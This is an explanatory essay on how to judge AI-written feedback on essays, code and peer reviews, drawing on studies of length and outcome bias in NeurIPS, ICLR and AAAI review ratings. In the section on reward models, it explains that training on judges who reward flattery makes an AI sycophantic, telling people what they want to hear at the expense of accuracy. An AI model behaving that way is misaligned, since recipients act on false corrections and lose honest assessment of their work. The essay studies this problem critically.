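# Whose satisfaction should count when AI judges people's work

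## The people who judge AI feedback and what they can judge

AI feedback is commentary that a language model writes on somebody's work, such as an essay, a computer program, a research paper or a grant application. Secondary school teachers have tried it on their students' assignments. According to *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026), two societies of economists have announced that they will add reports from Refine.ink, a commercial tool, to their journals' submission process. The usual way to find out whether such feedback is any good is to ask people, but the answer depends on who is asked. These answers influence which tools schools and journals adopt, and developers can train new models on them.

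In an invented case, a student hands in an essay arguing that the Irish famine alone brought about the repeal of Britain's Corn Laws in 1846. An AI system returns a friendly report with ten comments, which the student, her teacher and an outside examiner all read and judge honestly. The student likes the report because it is clear and gives her things to fix before the deadline. Her teacher finds it shallow because the comments deal with dates and topic sentences but miss the essay's main fault. The essay's own evidence contradicts its thesis, since it describes a campaign against the laws that began years before the famine. The examiner checks each comment and finds five of them wrong, including one that changes Prime Minister Robert Peel's party from Conservative to Whig.

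### What each judge can see

The student is the recipient, the person who did the work and gets the comments. In other settings the recipient is the author of a paper, an applicant for funds or a developer. Only recipients know for certain what they were trying to do, so they quickly spot a comment that misreads them. They are much less able to catch a false correction on a point they were unsure of. The student copied Peel's party from her notes and has no firm view on it, so she will probably make the change. Her grade and some of her pride also depend on the essay.

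The teacher is the supervisor, the person responsible for the work or for the decision about it. At a scientific conference this is the area chair, who oversees the reviewers of a group of papers. At a funding agency it is the programme officer, and in a software team it is the engineering lead. Supervisors see many pieces of work side by side. A teacher with thirty essays on the Corn Laws knows what a good one contains, and will notice if the system has made the same remark on all thirty. But supervisors are short of time and have decisions to defend, and either pressure can lead them to overrate a report.

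Third parties are people who neither did the work nor decide on it. They are either outside experts or people affected by the work. An outside expert, like the examiner, knows the subject and has nothing to gain from a kind or harsh verdict, but lacks context, such as what the class had covered. An affected party bears the consequences of the work, like the user whose files a bug deletes or the doctor who relies on a flawed paper. Affected parties may have the most to lose, but most never see the feedback and find out that it failed when something breaks.

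Real studies do not always sort people this neatly. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) collected ratings of reviews from authors, meta-reviewers (the conference's supervisors), outsiders with relevant expertise, and people who had reviewed the same paper. Those fellow reviewers did not write the paper and do not decide whether it is accepted, but they have made their own recommendations about it, so they are outside experts with a stake.

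### Three questions in one word

A satisfaction rating is a person's stated approval of feedback, given as a score, a like or a survey answer. People use these ratings to settle three separate questions: whose rating is accurate, whose approval gets the feedback used, and who has a claim to good feedback.

Accuracy is what researchers most often take for granted. Goldberg and colleagues list many experiments on peer review that treat ratings by editors or fellow reviewers as a "gold standard", but in their own data, reviews got higher ratings when they contained extra text that added nothing (length bias), and authors gave higher ratings to reviews with a favourable verdict (outcome bias). Ratings can still partly reflect a review's quality. In a 1998 experiment they describe, researchers wrote a fictitious manuscript with known flaws, sent it out for review and asked editors to grade the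 reviews. The grades rose somewhat with the number of flaws the reviewers had reported.

Two studies of people asking AI systems questions suggest that people can be satisfied with an answer, or trust an assistant, even when it is wrong. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals. Being fooled was not the only reason, because some people prefer a definite answer even when they suspect it is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants resisted an assistant's false claims one by one but ended up trusting it as much as other participants trusted a helpful one. They became sceptical only when an authoritative source told them the assistant had been wrong. Neither study concerned feedback on people's own work, where pride can also affect their reactions, so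 the size of the effect there is unknown.

There is only weak evidence that people act on the feedback they like. Jacobsen, Mertens and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Expert or Peer?*, gave 273 trainee teachers one message each, drawn at random from thirty that experts, fellow students or a language model had written about a faulty learning goal for a mathematics lesson. The trainees guessed who had written the message, rated it, and then rewrote the goal. They rated the model's messages as fairer and more useful when they thought a human had written them. The only significant predictor of uptake, meaning whether a person changes the work in response to the feedback, was the quality of the message as scored by trained coders. The trainees' own ratings had no detectable relation to what they implemented.

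That result needs some care because the learning goal was not the trainees' own, they were told to carry out the suggestions, and the analysis of uptake rests on 160 people. The ratings also partly reflected quality, since better messages were rated more useful. Still, the result is consistent with *The Future of Feedback* (Meyer, Köller and colleagues, 2026), a report from a workshop of 50 researchers. They agreed that feedback cannot work unless students use it, and noted a lack of evidence that students' perceptions predict engagement or learning.

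No experiment can settle who has a claim to good feedback. The Council of Science Editors' *2.3 Reviewer Roles and Responsibilities* gives a journal's reviewers duties to authors, editors and readers. Authors should get constructive, unbiased comments, editors an assessment of scientific merit, and readers a paper with enough detail for them to replicate the study. Editors also have responsibilities to the public as a whole. So a reader has a claim on a review that she will never see and could not rate. The student in the example does see her feedback, and she is entitled to correct comments even though she is happy with the wrong ones.

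### Feedback to improve and feedback to decide

Which judge to ask depends partly on what the feedback is for. The philosopher Michael Scriven separated formative evaluation, which aims to improve something, from summative evaluation, which supports a decision about it. Clinton and Hattie (2024), in *Revisiting and Expanding Scriven's Fallacies About Formative and Summative Evaluation*, repeat Robert Stake's illustration that tasting the soup is formative when the cook does it and summative when the guests do. They insist that the distinction lies in the purpose of the interpretation and that any test can serve either kind of evaluation.

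When comments are meant to improve an essay, the recipient's opinion is informative because only she can say whether she understood them and had time to act on them. For a grade or a funding decision, her approval is nearly irrelevant, and the supervisor has to ask whether the assessment ranks the work correctly against the others. Teachers in *AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025) made a similar distinction. They valued an AI grading system's written comments but distrusted its scores, which sometimes used different point scales for different students. They were also divided about the comments. While 41% found them useful for both teachers and students and 14% for students only, 24% called them vague or unhelpful and 18% incorrect or misleading.

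Feedback meant to improve work must be given carefully, and it isn't enough that the recipient likes it. Scriven listed the opposite view among his fallacies, arguing that a careless correction halfway through a project sends it in the wrong direction. Many institutions also want one text both to help improve the work and to judge it. NIAID, an American government institute that funds research on infectious diseases, refers applicants to a summary statement for the reviewers' critiques and the application's score, which is also the main basis for the funding decision. Some journals keep the two purposes separate by asking reviewers for two sets of comments, one for the author and a franker one for the editor.

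### Precision and recall

The examiner was complaining about precision, the share of the comments made that are correct and worth making. The teacher's complaint was roughly about recall, the share of the real problems that the comments identify. Suppose the student's essay has 20 real problems, and the five sound comments among the ten each identify a different one. Precision is then 5 out of 10, or 50%, and recall is 5 out of 20, or 25%.

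A system can easily improve its precision or its recall by letting the other fall. One that made only its two safest comments would reach a precision of 100% and a recall of 10%. One that made 60 comments and hit 18 of the 20 problems would have a recall of 90% and a precision of 30%, and the student would have to work out which 42 comments to ignore. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) found that, across 20 computer architecture submissions, the AI reviewer tended to raise more false alarms where it recovered more of the human reviewers' comments. But the study counted any comment that matched no human reviewer's concern as a false alarm, and some of those comments may have been right.

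Measuring both precision and recall usually takes two experiments. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker for objective mistakes in published AI papers. To measure precision, they reviewed 316 possible mistakes it had flagged and confirmed 263 (83.2%). They couldn't measure recall this way, because nobody has a full list of the mistakes in a real paper. So they inserted 90 mistakes into copies of five papers, and the checker found 60% of them.

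### Evidence that does not depend on approval

Planted errors are an independent measure of feedback quality, meaning one that does not depend on anyone's satisfaction. Litvak put 100 of them into ten psychology papers; the best system caught 71 and the worst 30. But planted errors may not resemble natural ones. Litvak's first batch was too basic to distinguish the models, and he made the test harder partly by deleting passages whose absence a careful reader would notice. A score of 71 therefore reflects his choice of errors as well as the system's ability. He also could not measure precision. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) narrowed this gap in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* by also running each system on clean copies and checking what it flagged. For most systems the false-positive rate was below 10%.

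Experts can instead check each criticism in turn, which keeps the errors natural. But experts sometimes disagree with each other and miss errors. In Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of published papers. When two of them judged the same criticism, they agreed 85.8% of the time on whether it was correct, but only 59.9% of the time on how significant it was. In a test reported in *EduPanel* (2026), experts caught 44% of the mistakes researchers had planted in an AI system's assessments of teaching videos.

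The number of AI comments people use is easy to count but hard to interpret, because a change of wording counts the same as the removal of a false claim. At the machine-learning conference ICLR, researchers gave reviewers AI comments on their reviews, and *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) estimates that 12,222 of those comments were incorporated into revised reviews. Of the reviewers who got comments, 23.6% used at least one. In *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026), the revisions were mostly polish and elaboration. One reviewer did not find the tool very useful but still expanded a review from about 200 words to 250 in response to it.

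A stricter test is whether the revised work is better, which is the outcome measured in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), a randomised trial in a large undergraduate course. But a draft can improve because the feedback gave away the solution, a known fault of AI feedback. Testing students later on a new task, without help, would reveal this. Later learning matters because students who rely on AI may lose long-term gains, as Meyer and colleagues warn. However, many other things affect students' learning between a comment and an exam, so it takes a large controlled trial to attribute any gain to the comment.

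For code and research papers, the equivalent measure is the bugs or errors found after release or publication. This measure is the closest to what affected parties care about, but it misses defects that nobody notices. Bianchi and colleagues' checker flagged at least one mistake in 2,481 of 2,500 papers that had already passed peer review.

### How ratings become a training signal

All of these measures are slow or expensive compared with a thumbs-up, so developers have a strong reason to train on approval. They first train a model, called a reward model, to predict people's ratings of a piece of text as a number. They then train the system that writes the feedback to produce reports that get higher numbers, without having to ask a person about each one.

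The ratings often take the form of comparisons. A person reads two reports, A and B, and picks one. The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out. Each report has a hidden score, r, and the probability that a judge prefers A to B is the logistic function of the difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

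If two reports have equal scores, the probability that a judge prefers either one is 50%. A lead of one point raises the probability for the higher-scoring report to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. Training searches for the scores that make people's actual choices as likely as possible. Only the differences between scores affect these probabilities, so adding ten points to every report would change nothing, and a score has no meaning as an absolute grade. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, calls the reward model a proxy for this reason, and adds that who supplies the labels determines which distinctions the model can learn. If the judges reward flattery, the model will learn to score flattery highly. This is one way an AI can become sycophantic, telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy.

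In the essay example, report A might be long and warm, while report B is short and points out that the evidence contradicts the thesis. If 73 of 100 students prefer A but only 27 of 100 teachers do, a reward model fitted to the students' choices scores A one point above B, and one fitted to the teachers' choices scores A one point below. If a developer pools the two sets of choices, A wins half the time, so the model scores the reports as equally good, even though neither group thinks they are.

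## NeurIPS 2022: how length and verdicts changed ratings of reviews

In the summer of 2022, while the machine-learning conference NeurIPS was choosing its papers, Goldberg and colleagues asked participants to rate the papers' peer reviews. Although humans wrote these reviews, the study is useful for judging AI feedback because authors, supervisors and outside experts all rated reviews on the same form, and because the researchers could make a review longer without adding to its content.

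The 7,740 participants were 3,429 authors, who rated the reviews of their own papers; 493 meta-reviewers, who rated reviews of a paper they were supervising; 2,395 reviewers, who rated other reviews of a paper they had also reviewed; and 1,423 outsiders with relevant expertise but no connection to the paper. They gave 24,638 ratings to 9,870 reviews. They were unpaid volunteers, and nothing depended on their ratings. The authors had read their reviews but did not yet know whether the conference would accept their papers.

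The form asked for an overall score from 1 to 7. Goldberg and colleagues described a 1 as, for example, a review that was short and dismissive or one that would fit any paper. A 4 was an acceptable review in which nothing stood out, and a 7 was one that helped the authors make a real improvement or supplied a fact crucial to the decision. Raters also used a five-point scale to show how much they agreed that the review showed an understanding of the paper, covered all the required aspects, supported its judgements and gave constructive feedback.

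### Reviews padded with empty text

To measure length bias, Goldberg and colleagues picked ten papers, took one review of each at random, and wrote a longer version by hand. They repeated the summary in other sections, pasted in the paper's abstract, wrote out the answers to multiple-choice questions, and announced what each section was about. One padded review introduced an objection with "The first weakness of the paper concerns the fact that", where the original had simply stated it. The average length rose from 268 words to 755.

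Each of 458 outsiders then rated one version of one review, without knowing that the experiment was about length. The short versions averaged 3.73 points and the long ones 4.29, so adding text with no new content raised the average rating by 0.56 points.

Averages treat the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 5 to 6, and raters may not see it that way. Goldberg and colleagues therefore also calculated a statistic, τ (tau), that depends only on which of two ratings is higher. Suppose that three people rate the short version of a review 3, 4 and 4, and three others rate the long version 4, 4 and 5. Matching every short rating with every long one gives nine pairs. The long version wins five of them and ties in four. A win counts as 1, a tie as a half and a loss as 0, so the total is 7 out of 9, and τ is 0.78. For all ten papers together, the formula is:

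$$\tau = \frac{W + T/2}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs made up of one rating of a review's long version and one rating of its short version, $W$ is the number of pairs in which the long version is rated higher, and $T$ is the number of ties. Each version got about 23 ratings, so every paper contributes more than 500 pairs. If length had no effect, τ would be about 0.5. It was 0.64, so a randomly chosen rating of a long version is higher than a randomly chosen rating of its short version 64% of the time, counting each tie as half.

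Chance differences between raters are very unlikely to explain this effect. The researchers shuffled the labels "long" and "short" among each review's raters 20,000 times, and fewer than one shuffle in 10,000 produced an effect as large. The 95% confidence interval, from 0.60 to 0.69, accounts only for chance variation in who rated the reviews. There were only ten reviews, and a different set might give a noticeably different figure.

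Padding raised all four of the more specific scores. Coverage rose the most, by 0.83 points on the five-point scale, while the other three rose by between 0.25 and 0.37. The likely reason is that the form told raters that a review with good coverage comments on the paper's soundness, presentation and contribution, and on its strengths and weaknesses. Some of the padding restated in sentences the soundness and presentation scores that the short version already listed. A rater ticking off the required topics would have found more text under each of them. Raters could easily make the same mistake with AI feedback, since a language model can write a fluent paragraph under every heading, whether or not the paragraph has any substance.

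Raters with experience supervising reviews also favored longer ones. Of the 458 raters, 124 were meta-reviewers for other papers. They rated the long versions 0.39 points higher, compared with 0.58 for ordinary reviewers, but this difference may be due to chance because the two groups' intervals overlap heavily. These meta-reviewers were acting as outside experts and had no decision to make about the paper. A supervisor who has to defend a decision might read more carefully, or more hurriedly.

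The padding trial left out authors because they had already seen the original reviews and would have noticed the changes, so it did not measure length bias in the people who receive reviews. Padding might impress an author less, because she would recognise her own abstract, or more, if she took a long review as a sign that the reviewer had taken trouble over her work. At another conference, CVPR 2012, authors found longer reviews slightly more helpful, but those reviews may really have been better.

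A busy rater has some reason to consider a review's length. Goldberg and colleagues cite a study in which journal articles that had received longer reviews were later cited more. Human reviewers have to spend time to write more, so a long review is some evidence of effort. A language model can add 500 words with almost no effort, so judging by length, which works tolerably well for human reviews, could badly mislead people when the reviewer is an AI.

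### Authors and the verdict on their papers

Authors gave higher ratings to reviews that scored their papers higher. Ratings by meta-reviewers, fellow reviewers and outsiders showed no strong trend of this kind. Five earlier studies had also found that authors prefer favourable reviews, but none could rule out that the favourable reviews were better written or better argued.

Goldberg and colleagues tried to rule it out by comparing pairs of reviews, one recommending acceptance and the other rejection. In each pair, the same author had rated both reviews of the same paper, so a strict author was never compared with a lenient one. The longer review was at most one and a half times the length of the shorter, which limited the influence of length. At least two non-authors had also rated each review, and their average scores for the two reviews were within one point of each other, so people with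 no paper at stake considered the reviews about equally good.

That left 418 pairs. Authors rated the favourable review higher in 82% of them, counting ties as half, and the average gap was 1.41 points. That gap is two and a half times the effect of padding, although the two figures come from different people and methods.

| Score | Gain from padding, rated by outsiders | Gain from a favourable verdict, rated by authors |
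|---|---|---|
| Overall (7-point scale) | 0.56 | 1.41 |
| Understanding (5-point scale) | 0.25 | 1.12 |
| Coverage (5-point scale) | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Substantiation (5-point scale) | 0.31 | 1.28 |
| Constructiveness (5-point scale) | 0.37 | 1.15 |

The comparison of verdicts was not an experiment, so real differences in quality might explain some of the gap. The matching rule allowed non-authors' ratings of the favourable review to be up to a point higher. Even if they had been a full point higher in every pair, 0.41 points of the gap would remain, though an average of two or three ratings is an unreliable measure.

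The authors may have been right to rate unfavourable reviews lower. They know their papers better than anyone else, and a reviewer who misreads a paper is probably more likely to reject it. An outsider could easily miss the misreading and rate the review as sound. Part of what looks like outcome bias may therefore be knowledge that the other raters lacked, and no comparison with those raters can rule this out. But an author who had spotted a misreading would have reason to lower the score for understanding, and perhaps for substantiation, and much less reason to deny that the review commented on soundness and presentation. Authors marked unfavourable reviews down by almost a full point there too, which looks more like annoyance affecting every answer on the form. They had nothing to gain from low ratings, since these had no effect on the reviewers or the decision.

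Both biases make it hard to interpret studies in which authors rate AI reviews. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* describes a survey in which 308 researchers received GPT-4's comments on their papers, and 82.4% found them more useful than those of at least some human reviewers. Goldberg and colleagues warn that such a result could be a false positive if the model's reviews were kinder or wordier than the human ones. The same caution applies to the AAAI-26 conference survey, in which authors and committee members rated AI reviews.

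### Agreement, leniency and noise

Apart from bias, ratings can be unreliable because people differ. Goldberg and colleagues looked at cases where two people had rated the same two reviews. Leaving out ties, the two raters preferred different reviews in 28% to 32% of cases, depending on which score the researchers used. People who rated at random would disagree half the time. Scientists are about as inconsistent when they judge papers. Reviewers at NeurIPS 2016 disagreed in 25% to 30% of such comparisons, and in a later experiment, co-authors comparing their joint papers disagreed 32% of the time.

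This much disagreement means that many ratings are wrong. Even if the raters had agreed, that would not have shown the ratings were right, because a shared liking for long reviews also makes raters agree more often.

To find out where the differences came from, the researchers split each rating into three parts:

$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

In the model, the rating $y_{ij}$ that person $j$ gives to review $i$ is the sum of the review's quality $f_i$, the person's general leniency or harshness $b_j$, and noise $\epsilon_{ij}$, which covers anything specific to that person's reaction to that review. For example, if a review deserves a 4, the rater's general leniency adds half a point, and noise subtracts one point, the rating is 3.5. The model is an approximation because the form allowed only whole numbers.

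The researchers then estimated how much quality, leniency and noise each vary. The variance in quality was 0.581. As a multiple of that, the variance in leniency was 0.78 for authors, 0.46 for meta-reviewers, 0.43 for fellow reviewers and 0.44 for outsiders. The variance in noise, which they assumed to be the same for everyone, was 1.47 times the variance in quality. In points on the seven-point scale, the standard deviation is about 0.8 for quality and 0.9 for noise. For leniency, it is about 0.7 among authors and 0.5 among everyone else.

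Authors differ from one another in generosity more than other raters do, but the noise is so large that this makes only a modest difference to a single rating. Quality accounts for 1 / (1 + 0.78 + 1.47), or 31%, of the variation in authors' ratings, and for about 34% in the other groups. By the same calculation, quality accounted for 45% of the variation when NeurIPS reviewers scored papers in 2014, which suggests that reviews are harder to rate than papers.

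Averaging five outsiders' ratings of the same review partly cancels out their whims and raises the share due to quality to about 72%. But feedback on a student's essay has only one recipient, so her rating can't be averaged with other recipients' ratings. If one person rates two reviews and only the difference between the ratings matters, that person's leniency also cancels out, but outcome bias remains because it makes an author more generous to one review than to the other.

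The model's "quality" term, $f_i$, measures what raters tend to agree on, which may differ from how good a review actually is. If all raters overrate padded reviews, $f_i$ will be too high for those reviews. The model also has no term for the verdict. An author whose reviewers all recommended rejection may rate every review low out of disappointment, and the model will attribute those ratings to general harshness. Some of the extra variation in authors' leniency is probably due to this outcome bias.

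Goldberg and colleagues found no sign that authors and outsiders disagree because they value different things in a review. They looked for the rule that best predicted a person's overall score from that person's four specific scores. A single rule for everyone had an average error of 0.457 points on new overall scores, and separate rules for the four groups did no better, at 0.465. Authors seem to want roughly what other people want from a review, but disagree with them about whether a given review provides it.

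### Editors' ratings and planted flaws

None of these figures shows whether highly rated reviews are better at finding a paper's flaws, which would take an independent measure to establish. According to the systematic review *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016), trials in medical publishing have mainly used editors' opinions or rating scales instead, and the validity of some of these measures is questionable.

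An exception is the 1998 experiment with a fictitious manuscript, which Callaham and three colleagues reported in *Reliability of editors' subjective quality ratings of peer reviews of manuscripts*. Over three and a half years, a journal's editors rated 4,161 reviews by 395 reviewers on a scale of 1 to 5. Of these reviewers, 124 also reviewed the fictitious manuscript. The researchers compared the number of flaws each of the 124 reported with that person's average rating from the editors. This comparison is less direct than Goldberg and colleagues' account implies, because the editors mostly rated reviews of other manuscripts.

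The correlation between reviewers' average ratings and the number of flaws they reported was 0.53, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Highly rated reviewers reported twice as many flaws as poorly rated ones. This is good evidence that supervisors' ratings track something real, though they leave more than 70% of the variation in the number of flaws unexplained. The result also depends on averaging about ten ratings per reviewer. Only 20% of the variation in single ratings came from differences between reviewers, so one editor's rating of one review would be a much weaker guide.

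Editors may have been responding partly to length here too. Reviewers who report more flaws usually write more, and the editors could have rewarded the extra text without checking it. They would then have favored the right reviewers because of length bias, as long as nobody was padding.

Unlike authors, who favored positive reviews, editors gave slightly lower ratings to reviewers who recommended acceptance more often (a correlation of −0.34). Their ratings had little to do with whether a reviewer's recommendation matched the editor's final decision. Neither recommending acceptance often nor matching the final decision was a useful guide to how many flaws a reviewer would find. The NeurIPS papers had no planted flaws, so there is no similar measure of how well authors' or outsiders' ratings track the flaws reviewers find, and authors who set aside their disappointment might judge reviews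 as well as editors do.

### AI feedback to reviewers at ICLR 2025

The autumn 2024 trial of AI comments on reviews at ICLR shows how these problems affect evidence about AI feedback. The recipients were the reviewers, who could revise their reviews or ignore the comments. Paper authors were affected parties because they had to respond to the reviews, though they never saw the AI comments.

The system looked for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. It used five copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5. Two drafted comments, one merged them, one checked them and removed trivial ones, and one arranged them for the reviewer. The designers told the system not to suggest new criticisms of the paper. Most of its comments asked for more detail, partly because it had to identify a misunderstanding with certainty, and quote the passage that proved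 it, before pointing it out.

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* reports that the organisers randomly selected 22,467 reviews, about half of the total, and that the AI system posted comments on 18,946 of them. Most of the others needed none. Of the reviewers who received comments, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. The comments led more reviewers to make changes, even though reviewers ignored more than four-fifths of the 69,836 comments they received.

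Revised reviews grew by 80 words on average, but the people who chose to revise may have been more conscientious than the rest, since reviewers who submitted early were more likely to revise. The fair comparison is between everyone selected for feedback, whose reviews grew by 21 words on average, and everyone in the control group, whose reviews grew by 7. The offer of AI feedback therefore added about 14 words to the average review.

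The main evidence that the revisions were improvements comes from two AI researchers, who compared original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, a post by Zou and Thakkar on the conference's blog, presents this as the share of cases in which AI feedback improved a review. But all 100 reviews came from reviewers who had received three or four comments and acted on more than 60% of them, so the figure applies to people who took most of the advice.

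Length appears to explain only a small part of that preference. At NeurIPS, the longer version won only 64% of the time, even with 487 words of pure padding. At ICLR, the revised version won 89% of the time, though the revision typically added about 80 words.

The two percentages are not really comparable, though. At NeurIPS different people rated the long and the short version, so differences in their leniency and noise in their ratings blurred the effect of length. At ICLR the same person saw both. Removing the differences in leniency would only raise the 64% to about 67%, based on estimates from the NeurIPS model, but noise could matter much more. A person who reads two nearly identical texts side by side will mainly notice the added sentences, and even a slight liking for detail could then settle almost every choice. Length might explain a good deal of the 89%, but we can't tell how much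 from the NeurIPS figures.

The trial did little to settle the question. Raters were not told which version was the revision, but they could still see which was longer, and the paper reports no comparison of versions of equal length. Its authors knew about length bias, because they cite Goldberg and colleagues on it to argue that language models could judge reviews more consistently than people. But Goldberg and colleagues point to several studies in which language models showed a strong bias towards longer answers when they acted as judges.

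The researchers could have run two checks with fairly little extra work. They could have added 80 words of filler to some of the original reviews and included them in the comparison. They could also have used the control group, where 2,103 reviewers revised their reviews without any AI comments. If raters had preferred those revisions almost as often as the ones made with AI comments, the AI advice would explain little of the preference.

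The examples in the paper suggest that the added words were of mixed value. One reviewer had complained in a single sentence that some theorems relied on a strong assumption. After the AI comment, the reviewer named two earlier papers that had gone beyond that assumption and asked the authors to discuss the difficulties of doing the same, which gave them much more to work with. Another reviewer had criticised a submission for testing its method on only one kind of visual task. The AI system offered two example questions, and the reviewer pasted them in word for word. A third had asked how a method performed on the language model Llama. The system pointed out that the submission already gave results for one version, so the reviewer asked about a newer one instead, which corrected the review with only a few extra words.

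Authors wrote 6% longer replies to reviewers in the feedback group, and those reviewers wrote 5.5% longer answers. The paper treats this as a sign of greater engagement and concludes that satisfaction rose on both sides, but it reports no satisfaction ratings, and a longer review may simply take longer to answer. Papers with at least one review in the feedback group had a slightly higher acceptance rate, 32.3% against 30.8%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

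The reviewers themselves were lukewarm about the comments. In *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?*, 51 people who had received the comments rated them on a seven-point scale, where 4 was neutral. Average ratings were a little above neutral for relevance (4.51) and for the idea of using such a tool again (4.49), but statistically indistinguishable from neutral for usefulness (4.24) and for being constructive (3.88). Yet 57% said they had revised their reviews, about twice the rate in the trial, so the survey probably attracted people who were more interested in the comments than most.

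The reviewers who received this AI feedback were less impressed than the outsiders who saw its results. They may have resented criticism of work they considered finished, much as authors resent a rejection. One reviewer disliked the tool because it was "like a critic". Or they may have judged the comments correctly. In interviews they complained that the advice was generic and concerned their wording, when their difficulty was deciding whether a paper was new and sound. If they were right, the outsiders preferred the resulting reviews because they were tidier and longer, though the judgements in them were much the same.

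More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise (a correlation of −0.30). They may have had less to fix, or been too sure of themselves to look for problems. Experts could tell which by checking whether the comments these reviewers ignored were correct.

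## AAAI-26: authors and committee members rate AI reviews

At ICLR, the AI system advised human reviewers, and authors never saw its comments. About a year later, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) used an AI system to review papers for its 2026 conference, AAAI-26. The system wrote one review of each of the 22,977 main-track papers that went to full review. Authors and committee members could then rate the AI and human reviews on many of the same questions.

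### How the system wrote a review

AAAI judges papers in two phases. Two people review each paper in Phase 1, and the committee then rejects some. The remaining papers get more human reviewers, and their authors can reply to the reviews. AAAI added a clearly labelled AI review in Phase 1. Unlike the human reviews, it contained no rating or recommendation, and people made all the decisions. Authors could rebut the AI review as they would a human one, according to AAAI's *Overview of the AI Review System*.

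The reviews came from OpenAI's model GPT-5. A text-recognition program first turned each PDF into plain text with the equations and tables marked up, because the model had misread them in early tests. GPT-5 then went through the paper in five stages:

- Story: whether the paper addresses a real gap and its evidence supports its main claim.
- Presentation: whether a researcher could easily follow it.
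- Evaluations: whether the datasets, comparisons and statistics are adequate.
- Correctness: whether the equations, proofs and algorithms hold up. The model could run code to check.
- Significance: how the work compares with published research, which the model looked up on the web.

The model merged its findings into a draft, checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims, and revised it. Generating all the reviews took less than a day. A second model then screened the reviews for offensive language, bias and anything that revealed the authors' identities, and the organisers read the ones it flagged.

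The organisers also checked 100 reviews for invented references, a well-known fault of language models. An automated checker flagged ten of the 1,356 references. When the organisers looked these up, they found one mistake, a real paper credited to the wrong venue. This is an independent but narrow measure of quality, since a real reference can still be irrelevant.

### Who answered the survey

Each questionnaire covered one review, and respondents rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed with statements about it. The University of Texas at Austin's *Study Details* (2025) states that the survey was optional, anonymous and unpaid, and that people could skip any question.

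| Respondents | Ratings of AI reviews | Ratings of human reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 575 | 2,500 |
| Committee members | 1,305 | 879 |

The committee members include ordinary reviewers as well as the senior members and area chairs who supervise them, so the results don't show what the supervisors alone thought.

Few people responded, and those who did were probably unusual. Authors rated at most 2.5% of the AI reviews, and committee members at most 5.7%. The two groups also seem to have responded for different reasons. Authors rated more than four human reviews for every AI review, while committee members rated about three AI reviews for every two human ones, although every paper had more human reviews than AI reviews. Some authors may have wanted to complain about a human reviewer, and some committee members may have had strong views about AI. Neither group's average is a reliable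 guide to what non-respondents thought.

### Better at finding errors, worse at judging their importance

Respondents thought the AI reviews found more technical errors, raised more new points and were more thorough. They also preferred the AI's suggestions for the research. But they thought the AI reviews emphasized minor issues more, contained more technical errors of their own, and gave slightly more bad advice. For the last three statements in the table, a positive difference means the AI reviews were rated worse.

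| Statement about the review | Average agreement, AI minus human |
|---|---|
| It accurately identified technical errors | +0.67 |
| It raised points the respondent had not considered | +0.61 |
| It was thorough | +0.48 |
| It overemphasised minor issues | +0.38 |
| It made technical errors | +0.22 |
| It gave wrong or unhelpful suggestions | +0.11 |

Respondents thought the AI reviews both found more errors and made more. Both can be true, because a review that makes twice as many technical claims can easily contain more correct claims and more incorrect ones. The survey did not measure precision, the share of a review's comments that are correct.

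These answers also depend on how carefully the respondent read the paper. The reviewers' form asked whether the AI review "accurately identified technical errors in the paper that I had not discovered", according to a committee member who transcribed it in the thread under Joanne's forum post *AAAI First to Pilots AI-Assisted Peer Review, Stirring Global Academia*. A reviewer who skimmed the paper will have missed many errors, and may also be less likely to check whether the AI's claims are true.

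The size of the differences is uncertain because the organisers pooled authors' and committee members' ratings into one average for AI reviews and another for human reviews. Authors supplied 31% of the AI ratings but 74% of the human ones, so if authors are harsher judges, they pull down the human average much more than the AI average. In a hypothetical example, authors give AI reviews 3.5 and human reviews 3.0, while committee members give them 4.0 and 3.8. The AI reviews then lead by 0.5 points among authors and 0.2 among committee members, but the pooled lead is 0.64, which is larger than either. The real distortion could be smaller or run the other way. The organisers also compared the groups separately and found larger differences among authors than among committee members.

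Only 13.8% of committee respondents said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper. The timetable partly explains this. Senior members could read the AI review as soon as it existed, but ordinary reviewers saw it only after a Phase 1 rejection or when the authors were about to reply. By then they had written their own reviews, and if the paper had been rejected, changing their minds could no longer help it. Still, the figure suggests that many of the new points people credited to the AI mattered little to whether a paper deserved acceptance.

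The written comments, which the organisers sorted into themes with a language model, support that reading. Respondents praised the AI reviews for their breadth and for catching errors that human reviewers had overlooked. The most common complaint was that the AI judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly. Respondents also complained that it dwelt on minor issues and wrote reviews so long that they created extra work. One author thought the review raised almost all the necessary concerns but sometimes read like an exhaustive checklist that did not show which ones mattered most.

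The committee member in the thread Joanne started had read five AI reviews and similarly complained that they overstated technical faults, though they were exhaustive and mostly cited real papers. One treated a missing normalisation step as an error, though the paper's authors might have left it out on purpose. The committee member added that checking every technical claim might not be realistic. If so, some respondents probably gave the reviews credit for finding errors that the respondents had not confirmed.

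The praise and the complaints are compatible, because a review that lists everything will catch most problems but make the serious ones hard to find among the trivial ones. Authors who plan to revise can work through a long list and skip what they don't need. A committee member has to decide how much the problems matter, which a list without priorities doesn't show.

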